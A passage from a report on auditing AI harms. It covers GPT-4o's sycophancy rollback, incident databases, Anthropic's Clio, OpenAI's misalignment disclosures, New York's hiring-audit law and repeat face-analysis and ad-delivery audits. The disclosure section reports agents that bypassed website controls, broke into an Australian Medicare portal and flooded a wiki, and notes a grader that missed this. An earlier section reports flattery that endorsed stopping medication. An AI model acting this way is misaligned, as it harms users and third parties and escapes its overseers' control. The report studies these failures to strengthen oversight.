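None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. The user trial was misleading because flattery can raise the approval it measured. OpenAI had to weigh good numbers against the unease of a few testers, and it released the update.

OpenAI had foreseen this kind of harm. Its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance. But nobody had turned these concerns into a test that could stop a release.

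The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Dai and colleagues describe complaints on social media that ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Other users tried absurd or dangerous prompts to see how far the flattery would go. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company did not estimate in either of its accounts of the episode how many of them received harmful advice.

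OpenAI announced that it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some updates early
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback.

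The new sycophancy tests should help OpenAI catch the same failure if it recurs. OpenAI's promise to let testers' concerns block a release is more useful for harms that nobody has listed, because a tester can notice that something is wrong before anyone knows how to measure it.

### Why a viral harm is the easy case

Complaints about sycophancy spread easily on social media because the problem seemed to affect every kind of user, and anyone could produce a funny or alarming example. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts were a crude way of pooling these complaints, which let OpenAI see that many people had the same problem. OpenAI also had a simple remedy, which was to restore the earlier version.

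At about the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT appeared to have fed "spiritual delusions". Many of these crises had lasted for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. National magazines covered the stories, but no comparably quick fix followed. Dai and colleagues think this was mainly because the problem was more complex, but they also speculate that individual stories put less pressure on a company than a visible pattern does. Another difficulty is that someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a great truth has no reason to complain about it.

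Dai and colleagues add that some failures affect only a small share of users, in ways that nobody could turn into a popular post.

### Incident databases

Incident databases can show an auditor how other systems have gone wrong. The AI Incident Database contained more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Hoffmann used over 200 of them to categorize the ways AI causes harm, then tested the categories on a random sample of 200.

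Three of the categories involve an intention to harm: someone designs a system to do harm, misuses an ordinary system or attacks one. The other three are unintentional:

- **AI failure:** the system makes errors, breaks down or produces biased output.
- **Failure of human oversight:** the people supervising the system do not correct it.
- **Integration harm:** the system works as intended but causes harm in its setting, as at Starbucks and in Chicago.

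AI failure was the most common category, with 89 of the 200 incidents. An auditor can check a plan against the list, since testing a system's accuracy covers only part of the list.

One of Hoffmann's examples of failed oversight shows that an auditor can sometimes find an unexpected harm from simple totals. A testing company used voice recognition to detect people who had taken an English test on behalf of immigrants to the UK. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers nevertheless declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations. Anyone who saw the 97% figure should have suspected the software, even if they had not predicted this harm.

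Hoffmann warns that the database overrepresents dramatic events and those related to current debates because it depends on journalists. Integration harm may be underrepresented because it is less spectacular. Outsiders also often lack basic facts about the system. In 48 of the 200 cases, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an existing model or built one to do harm.

Slow harms, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships, rarely produce a single event that a database can record. Somebody also has to connect a harm to an AI system before the harm can count as an AI incident. For example, a person in Chicago who waited too long for the police would probably not have blamed a gunfire detector.

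### Why incident counts are not rates

Mengesha and colleagues' warning about counting database entries can be written as a formula:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose people use a system 10 million times in its first year and it causes one harm per 100,000 uses, or 100 harms. If journalists report 10% of these, the database gains 10 entries. The next year, people use it 40 million times, but the provider halves the rate to one harm per 200,000 uses, so it causes 200 harms. If press interest has grown and journalists report 20% of them, the database gains 40 entries.

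The count has quadrupled, although total harm has only doubled and each use has become half as risky. A reader who sees only the counts of 10 and 40 cannot work this out, because the number of uses and the share of harms that reach the press are unknown. For the same reason, Hoffmann's sample does not show that AI failure causes 89 in every 200 harms in the world.

### Searching conversations for patterns

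A chatbot's provider has records of use that no journalist can see, but there are far too many conversations for people to read, and they contain private information. Anthropic built Clio to analyse them in stages:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries into clusters.
3. A model gives each cluster a title and description.
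4. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any that still contain private information.
5. Clio arranges the rest into broad and narrow topics for staff to explore.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it assigned 94% to the right category. This shows it can sort known topics, which is easier than recognising an unfamiliar harm. It has had some success with unfamiliar harms in real conversations. For example, it revealed a network of accounts using Claude to produce search engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, but the conversations together showed coordinated abuse.

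The researchers found the classifiers' errors by having a model score how concerning each conversation was, then looking for clusters where the scores didn't match the classifiers' flags. For example, the classifiers often flagged the résumé requests, which the model scored as harmless. They also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which the model scored as concerning.

Clio detects only patterns shared by many conversations, which is its main weakness as a way to find unforeseen harm. A rare but catastrophic case may never form a cluster, and the privacy rules remove small clusters from ordinary analyses. Anthropic drops those rules in its safety investigations, but a single extreme case can still go undetected. Clio also has no data on what people do after a chat ends, so it can find dangerous advice but cannot show whether anyone took it.

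Sharma and colleagues used Clio to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem was severe potential to distort beliefs. It appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, which is still a large number of people for a widely used chatbot. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could seldom tell from a transcript what the person did next.

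They also examined conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for these harms appeared to rise, particularly after May 2025. The researchers could not determine why, though different people may have been giving feedback. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a provider that looks for harm in low ratings would tend to miss them, as OpenAI did in its user trial.

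OpenAI has since tried another approach, described in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026). AI models search for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules. In one, ChatGPT misread an ambiguous request and wrote a spreadsheet command that deleted all the user's data.

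This method can find problems that nobody has listed, including some that users do not recognise. But it starts from unhappy users, so it will probably miss people who enjoy being misled, and it can also miss harm to third parties. One search turned up a user who wanted help asking someone for a gift card, a common element of romance scams. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch", because the model had flagged the user's own distress, not the danger to the other person. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

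### Interviews and observation

Some harms leave no trace in a chat or a news story, so auditors also need to talk to people and watch them work. In an open-ended interview, the auditor asks what has changed since the system arrived, without suggesting an answer. A Starbucks employee could easily have described the scheduling problem. An observer in a Chicago dispatch room might have noticed that officers were out responding to gunfire alerts when other calls came in.

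Dai and colleagues observe that Mozilla's YouTube study and the FairFare project for ride-hailing drivers quantified what viewers and drivers already suspected. Interviews can therefore suggest what to measure, as community workshops do. OpenAI's hands-on testers also worked partly without a checklist, and their unease was the clearest warning the company had before the April release.

People can describe an effect without knowing its cause. A vague remark that a model feels "slightly off" is also easy to overrule when every metric looks good.

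### When the provider decides what to disclose

Outsiders have even less information about AI agents, which use websites and other software to carry out tasks on their own. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's public edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The company said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

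On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary framework and six reports in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means that a model acts in ways its developers did not authorise and would not want. By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to find them or make them public. In one, an agent bypassed the controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI model that graded the agent's work did not consistently mark this as a problem.

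A breach in Australia shows how long disclosure can take even after the provider knows. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents that the government gave to parliament:

- **19 June:** An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.
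- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a review of "billions" of agent test and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff noticed the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirmed the weakness in the portal.

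The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and the public learned of it later that month. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information.

At least 83 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email, and OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of those days. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. An audit of OpenAI's released products would have excluded it, and a survey of those products' users would not have reached the Australian agency. A plan that covers agents needs to include the provider's own testing whenever that testing can affect outside systems.

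The count of 19 incidents does not show how often the agent causes harm. OpenAI chose which incidents to publish and may not have found them all, and many of the "billions" of runs may have given the agent no opportunity to do damage. Dividing 19 by the number of runs would therefore give a tiny number that is not a reliable rate of harm. Comparing companies by their disclosures would also penalise the more open ones, since a provider that published nothing would have a count of zero.

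### What an audit may say about other harms

Suppose an auditor reads n randomly chosen conversations and finds no example of a particular harm. If the harm occurs in a share r of all conversations, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3 ÷ n. After 1,000 conversations with no example, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. Among 10 million conversations, that rate allows for up to about 30,000 harmful ones.

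The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every example. If the auditor recognises only a share d, the limit becomes:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)

If d is one half, the limit doubles to 0.6%. For a harm that the auditor cannot recognise at all, d is zero and the sample sets no limit, however many conversations it contains. Auditors often cannot recognise slow harms, because each conversation looks normal when read alone.

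If an audit looked for a specific harm and found no sign of it, the auditor can therefore report that and state how large a problem the search could have missed. For harms the audit was not planned to look for, the auditor can only list the groups, uses and period covered, describe any open-ended search and report what it found. Calling the system "safe" or "free of harm" goes beyond that evidence. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

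These findings also go out of date as the system and its uses change. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, so an auditor who revisited the audit plan only for major releases would have missed the update.

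## New York City's bias audit law in practice

Local Law 144 requires New York City employers to publish audits of their hiring software. It is the best-documented test so far of mandatory published audits. Researchers have searched for the audits and interviewed the auditors. The state comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, has examined how the city enforces the law.

### What the law requires

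New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The law covers software that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement.

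The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, gave that phrase a narrow meaning in its rules of April 2023. The law applies only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the software's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's opinion.

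An employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight in its hiring decisions, and a written test and an interview 30% each, needs an audit. If the employer weights all three equally, it probably doesn't need one, although the software may still keep the same people from getting the job.

DCWP sets out further limits on the law's scope in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), its guidance for employers. The job must be linked to an office in the city. Software that searches a résumé database or invites people to apply is exempt, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position. The audit needs to cover only sex and race, so an employer can comply without checking for bias by age or disability. The employer, not the vendor that built the software, is responsible for complying.

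The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website or link to one. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the number whose group is unknown, and the selection or scoring rates and impact ratios. It may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. At least ten business days before using such a tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree.

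The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unaudited use is a separate violation, so penalties for a full year of it would total at most about $547,000. Failing to notify an applicant is also a separate violation, and the total could be far higher if the city counted a violation for every applicant who wasn't notified.

Local Law 144 does not bar an employer from using a tool, whatever the audit finds. If software selected Black applicants at a tenth of the rate of White applicants, the employer could publish the impact ratio of 0.1 and keep using the software without violating this law. The employer might well be violating other laws against discrimination, and applicants can still sue under those. DCWP enforces only the duties to audit, publish and notify, and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human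 Rights.

### A search of 391 employers

The city keeps no central register of the audits, so checking whether employers comply means searching each employer's website. For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to do this as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles and recording anything that might be an audit or a notice. The researchers then removed the false matches and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

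| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers posted both documents. The count of notices may be too low, because the students did not apply for jobs and so could not see notices that employers email to applicants. The share with audits is probably higher than among all the city's employers, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits. Most of the others had hired Cornell graduates, so the search shows little about jobs in shops or warehouses.

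### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have used it in a way the law does not cover. Others may have been unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or unwilling to publish a bad result. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell these cases apart. The researchers call this "null compliance".

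The problem is the denominator:

compliance rate = employers that posted an audit ÷ employers the law covers

Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 posted an audit. If the law covered only those 14, the compliance rate was 100%; if it covered 140, 10%; and if it covered all 267, 5%. Finding the true rate would require knowing how much weight each employer's staff give to the software, which the employers decide for themselves. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

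Missing audits also distort the published results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that the students found were below 0.8, but an employer with a low ratio has good reason to hide it, because the audit could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs more than the city's fine. The researchers knew of one employer that had taken down a report with low ratios, though it did not reply when they contacted it.

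Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they collected. The two findings can both be true, partly because each audit contains many ratios, so most audits can include a low one even if low ratios are rare overall.

Applicants seem unlikely to use the audits often to decide where to apply, although the law's supporters expected them to. In searches that failed to find an audit, the students clicked through an average of 19 pages, and *Null Compliance* judged that none of the reports explained enough to guide an applicant. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its software. Even an applicant who understood an impact ratio of 0.85 would not know whether the same employer's recruiters did better or worse without the software.

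### What the auditors described

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews conducted with 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Its research team collaborated with the *Null Compliance* team, so the two studies are not entirely independent. Most of the auditors supported the law's aims but did not think it worked well.

Their main complaint was that employers could decide they were exempt. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition of a covered tool. In public comments on the draft rules, civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, while industry groups wanted to keep it. *Auditing Work* calls this phrase a last-minute addition, but it was already in the law the council passed in 2021. DCWP later added a narrow definition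 of it.

Auditors also struggled to get data. The law binds the employer, but the vendor often holds the records, and some vendors were reluctant to release them. One auditor said they had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". Others said non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access.

Once auditors had the data, the rules left them a lot of freedom. One auditor said an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The city forbids auditors to guess applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said auditors often inferred them from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half the applicants were women, because about half the US population is. That assumption isn't enough to measure bias, because the auditor also needs to know how many of the women the software selected.

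Interviewees disagreed about what an auditor's job was. Some only calculated the ratios and wrote the report, while others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on reducing bias or certified audits by other firms. Some employers had asked one of their own departments to do the audit, although DCWP's guidance rules out anyone who works for the employer.

Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. This is the best evidence that employers hide unfavourable results, but it comes from a small group of auditors, and the study does not estimate how many audits went unposted.

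### The comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the system "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The comptroller's staff tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's general information line, and 75% of their test complaints never reached DCWP because operators sent them elsewhere. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

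Filing a complaint would have been hard even if every call had reached the right office. DCWP asks people to explain the suspected violation and give the tool's name and type, which applicants are unlikely to know if the employer sent no notice.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. Some companies may have had more than one, and nobody had established that every violation was real. Still, the difference is too large to dismiss, especially since DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

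The choice of companies was a more serious weakness. DCWP took the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the ACLU, which had identified the companies because they had published audits. The review therefore covered only employers that had at least tried to comply and missed those that had posted nothing.

*Null Compliance* says DCWP relies on complaints because the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. The comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. The law's text supports the comptroller's conclusion, since it lets the city's lawyers bring any action needed to correct a violation and does not require a complaint first. DCWP itself said it relied on complaints because it lacked resources.

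DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to give clearer instructions for filing complaints, track complaints from start to finish, check that employers renew their audits each year and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it refused to research why so few people complain or to create a process for finding violations without complaints. It also declined to investigate all the possible violations the comptroller found.

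The agency said it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a weak defence, because an agency that lost three-quarters of test complaints and reviewed only companies with published audits would have seen little sign of non-compliance even if most employers were breaking the law.

### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP commissioner in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the agency's budget and staff. The agency also has a new research and analytics division for complex investigations. The alert lists algorithmic decision-making as one of the agency's early priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens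 workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws.

These changes weaken the argument that DCWP lacks the resources to look for violations, but they don't show that it has fined an employer for using an unaudited tool. Much of the activity WilmerHale describes concerns prices and subscriptions, and the proposed rules it lists concern hidden fees and AI chatbots. In August 2026, DCWP still stated on its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

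New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also requires the city's technology department to study how the city's own use of these tools affects its employees, including in hiring. The department must report within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for finishing it. The law places no new duties on private employers.

In 2026, the comptroller followed up on a 2023 audit of the city's own AI and found that, by April, the city had only partly carried out the audit's recommendations. According to City & State (2026), the city had written definitions of AI, set up a steering committee and started assessing risks, but some assessments were voluntary, and the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used. An agency that failed to report a tool could avoid scrutiny, much as a private employer can by deciding that Local Law 144 does not apply.

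### The case for the law

Defenders of the law argue that a first attempt was bound to have faults. One person interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that later attempts would not be better without it.

The law has produced information that did not exist before. Because employers had to publish their audits, Gerchick and colleagues could identify statistical faults in 116 of them, and the comptroller could check DCWP's review. A voluntary or confidential scheme would have given outsiders much less to criticise.

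The law also created work for auditors, some of whom went on to help clients manage data or prepare for other AI laws. One auditor compared clients' reactions to bad results with the stages of grief, from denial to acceptance. Another said the audits had encouraged ordinary staff to take part in decisions about AI. These accounts are plausible, but they come from people who sell the services, and none of them measured whether the clients' hiring became fairer.

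*Null Compliance* criticizes the law but concludes that it is most likely to work by making employers consider whether they need the software at all. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported the same reaction from other employers, even though the city was not enforcing the law.

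An employer that gives up its hiring software removes any bias the software caused, but it may not discriminate less, because it goes back to human recruiters, whom the law does not require anyone to audit. Nobody has shown whether the law has increased or reduced discrimination in the city's hiring, and the published audits are too incomplete to settle the question.

### Which failures a better law could fix

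The worst failures come from how the city wrote and enforced this law, not from auditing itself. Employers can decide that they are exempt because the law's definition of a covered tool depends on how they use its score. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives it. Both studies recommend a central register of audits. Together, these changes would make it much easier to identify employers that had failed to publish their audits.

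*Auditing Work* also recommends placing duties on vendors, which would solve much of the problem with data. The city has little power over vendors based elsewhere, so a state or national legislature would probably have to impose them. Legislators could also set standards for auditors and give them a right to the records they need.

DCWP could have avoided the misrouted calls and superficial reviews without changing the law. It could also start looking for employers that have posted nothing, for example by asking large employers which tools they use.

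A minimum impact ratio would be harder to get right. *Null Compliance* suggests that even an arbitrary minimum would improve the law, since employers could no longer publish a serious disparity and ignore it. But auditors would then be under more pressure to produce a passing figure, as pollution auditors in Gujarat were, so someone the employer did not choose would need to recheck their results. A minimum could also penalise a valid test that produces a low ratio.

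Under almost any law that requires published audits, companies would still have a legal reason to avoid an audit or hide a bad result. Legislators could shield companies from liability for what they publish, but this would weaken the legal position of the people harmed. The federal retreat from disparate-impact cases may have a similar effect, because employers who fear regulators less have less reason either to hide a low ratio or to correct it.

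Published ratios would also not show how applicants would have fared without the automated tool. *Null Compliance* proposes that employers also publish figures for the alternative, such as decisions by recruiters. Applicants could then compare the two, though a difference might be due to the kinds of people or jobs in each group. Missing data on race and sex would remain a problem.

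## Whether systems are corrected or withdrawn after an audit

Under New York's law, an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the software. Most auditors elsewhere can't force a correction either, so any correction depends on the audited organisation. Researchers have checked whether corrections followed for only a few systems, mainly in face analysis and advertising.

### What would count as evidence

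A company's announcement that it has fixed a problem is weak evidence that it has. A repeat measurement by an outsider, using the original method, is much stronger evidence. It shows whether the system changed, but not whether the audit caused the change.

Software often improves without an audit, so to judge whether an audit led to a correction, researchers need to compare audited systems with similar ones that nobody audited. The audit's effect is the difference between the two groups' changes, as in the example of welfare offices that received a tool at different times.

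Researchers also need to know what happened to the people affected by the system. A company can improve a score without making anyone better off, and an agency that withdraws a biased model may return its decisions to staff who are just as biased. None of the AI audit studies described here has all three kinds of evidence.

### Gender Shades and the repeat test

The best-known case began with an audit of software that guesses whether a face is male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing set of test photographs and 86.2% of another. They therefore built a more balanced set from photographs of members of parliament and used it in May 2017 to test products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese brand. Digital Government Hub's summary of the study, *Gender Shades* (2018), gives error rates as high as 34.7%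 for darker-skinned women and as low as 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

The researchers sent the three companies the paper, which did not name them, in December 2017 and named them publicly the following February. IBM released a new version of its product after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. In August 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test on all three and added Amazon and Kairos.

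| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between groups, 2017 | Gap between groups, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

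The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates. In 2018, darker-skinned women had the highest error rate and lighter-skinned men the lowest at all five companies. The three companies named in the first audit had improved most for darker-skinned women, whose error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

IBM's case shows why an outsider should do the repeat measurement. The company reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women from its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only results with a confidence score above 99%, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted the software's best guess for every face it detected.

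The two researchers had not given the photographs to any company before the repeat test. But the published paper contained enough information to reconstruct the set, so a company could have tuned its software to those faces. A test on new photographs would have ruled this out.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that the audit caused the improvements, but it is not a randomised experiment. The first audit's companies were chosen partly for their market share, and the researchers added Amazon after learning that police used its software. They had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, so they could not calculate how much either had improved over the same period. Amazon's overall error rate in 2018 was already lower than those of IBM and Face++ in 2017. Kairos was also a poor example of an unaudited company, because it had responded publicly to the first audit.

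The follow-up does not prove that the original audit caused the companies to respond, as a commentary in Communications of the ACM points out. But the audit is the most likely explanation for much of the change. Microsoft and IBM both referred to it when they released their updates, and Microsoft described how it had changed its training data and testing so that its system would perform comparably across skin tones and genders.

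Withdrawal took longer. In June 2020, during protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon said they would stop selling the technology to police, at least temporarily. The audit had helped campaigners make their case, but by then more than two years had passed since the audit and much else had changed.

### Narrow correction

A company may correct only what the auditor measured. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) checked for this in *Saving Face*. In October 2019, they tested five functions of face analysis software from three companies on photographs of 80 celebrities. Auditors had already published results on gender classification for Microsoft and Amazon, and both companies had since released new versions. No earlier audit had covered the third company, Clarifai. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points,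 between the groups for which each product did best and worst.

| Function | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Guessing age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face in a picture | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft and Amazon had their smallest gaps on gender, the task that auditors had publicly tested, and their largest on age. Clarifai had its largest gap on gender. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks the auditors examined.

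A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that guessing someone's age is harder than classifying their gender. Microsoft and Amazon classified gender correctly in more than 99.7% of the photographs, which left almost no room for a gap. But difficulty cannot explain all of the pattern, since Clarifai was the least accurate of the three on age and still had a smaller gap on age than on gender. Amazon's gender gap had also been 31.4 points a year earlier, although on different photographs.

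Companies can also neglect people the audit left out. *Saving Face* cites transgender Uber drivers who could not start work because face analysis software locked them out of their accounts. An audit that sorts everyone into male and female would not reveal that problem, and a company that responds by improving how its software sorts people into those two categories may entrench it.

A correction can cause a new harm. IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs to address the weaknesses that Gender Shades had exposed. The photographs were licensed for reuse, but neither the people who uploaded them nor the people in them had agreed to their use for face recognition.

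Examining how a company develops its products might lead to broader corrections. *Saving Face* cites studies of tax audits in Australia and Malaysia, where officials checked companies' internal procedures as well as the documents they submitted, and the companies then paid more of the tax they owed. This is only indirect evidence for AI, but the same reasoning applies, because a company that routinely tests every function on every group should find problems that an outside auditor did not think to measure.

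### Facebook's adverts from 2019 to 2025

Outside researchers have repeatedly tested how Facebook delivers adverts, so the system can be compared before and after a legal settlement. An advertiser chooses who may see an advert, and Facebook's software then decides which of those people do see it. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on adverts to study the second step.

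Researchers ran job adverts on Facebook with identical targeting, but the audience was 90% male for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. To find out why, they made some images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank square while software could still read the picture. Facebook still delivered these adverts differently depending on the hidden image, so its software was predicting who would be interested, and the skew did not depend on how viewers reacted.

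The gender skew in Facebook's job ads could have arisen because more men than women were qualified for some jobs. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this explanation with pairs of jobs that required similar qualifications. One pair was delivery driving for Domino's, where most drivers were men, and for Instacart, where most were women. Facebook still skewed ad delivery by gender in a way that qualifications could not justify. They found no such skew on LinkedIn. Two years after the first study, the problem persisted on the platform that researchers had publicly criticised.

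The US government sued Meta, Facebook's owner, in June 2022 and settled the same day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* states that Meta had to stop using one targeting tool for housing adverts and build a system to reduce disparities in their delivery. If the new system proved inadequate, the government would take Meta to court. The lawsuit resulted partly from a federal housing department investigation, so the settlement cannot be attributed to the outside tests alone.

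Meta's new system compares the people who could see an advert with those who do, and adjusts the advert's bids for space to bring the two closer together. The settlement measures the remaining difference, which it calls variance, separately for sex and for estimated race:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |group's expected share of views − its actual share|

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* sets out the main targets for the end of 2023. Meta had to keep variance by sex at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing adverts, and variance by estimated race at or below 10% for 81.0%. If men and women should each account for 50% of an advert's views but the split is 40% to 60%, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%.

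Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, checked the result from outside Meta. They ran each advert twice, once labelled as housing, which turns the new system on, and once without the label. Because Meta can reject housing adverts that lack the label, they used adverts unrelated to housing, such as ones for golf and a hair product. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure delivery by race and half to measure delivery by gender.

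Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the new system. With it, variance fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender had less room to improve because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests.

These figures may make the system look better than it is. The researchers had no access to the expected shares Meta uses, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the adverts that ran with the system on, and those adverts were bound to be fairly close to their own average. But the change in delivery was large. The audience for the hair product advert was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

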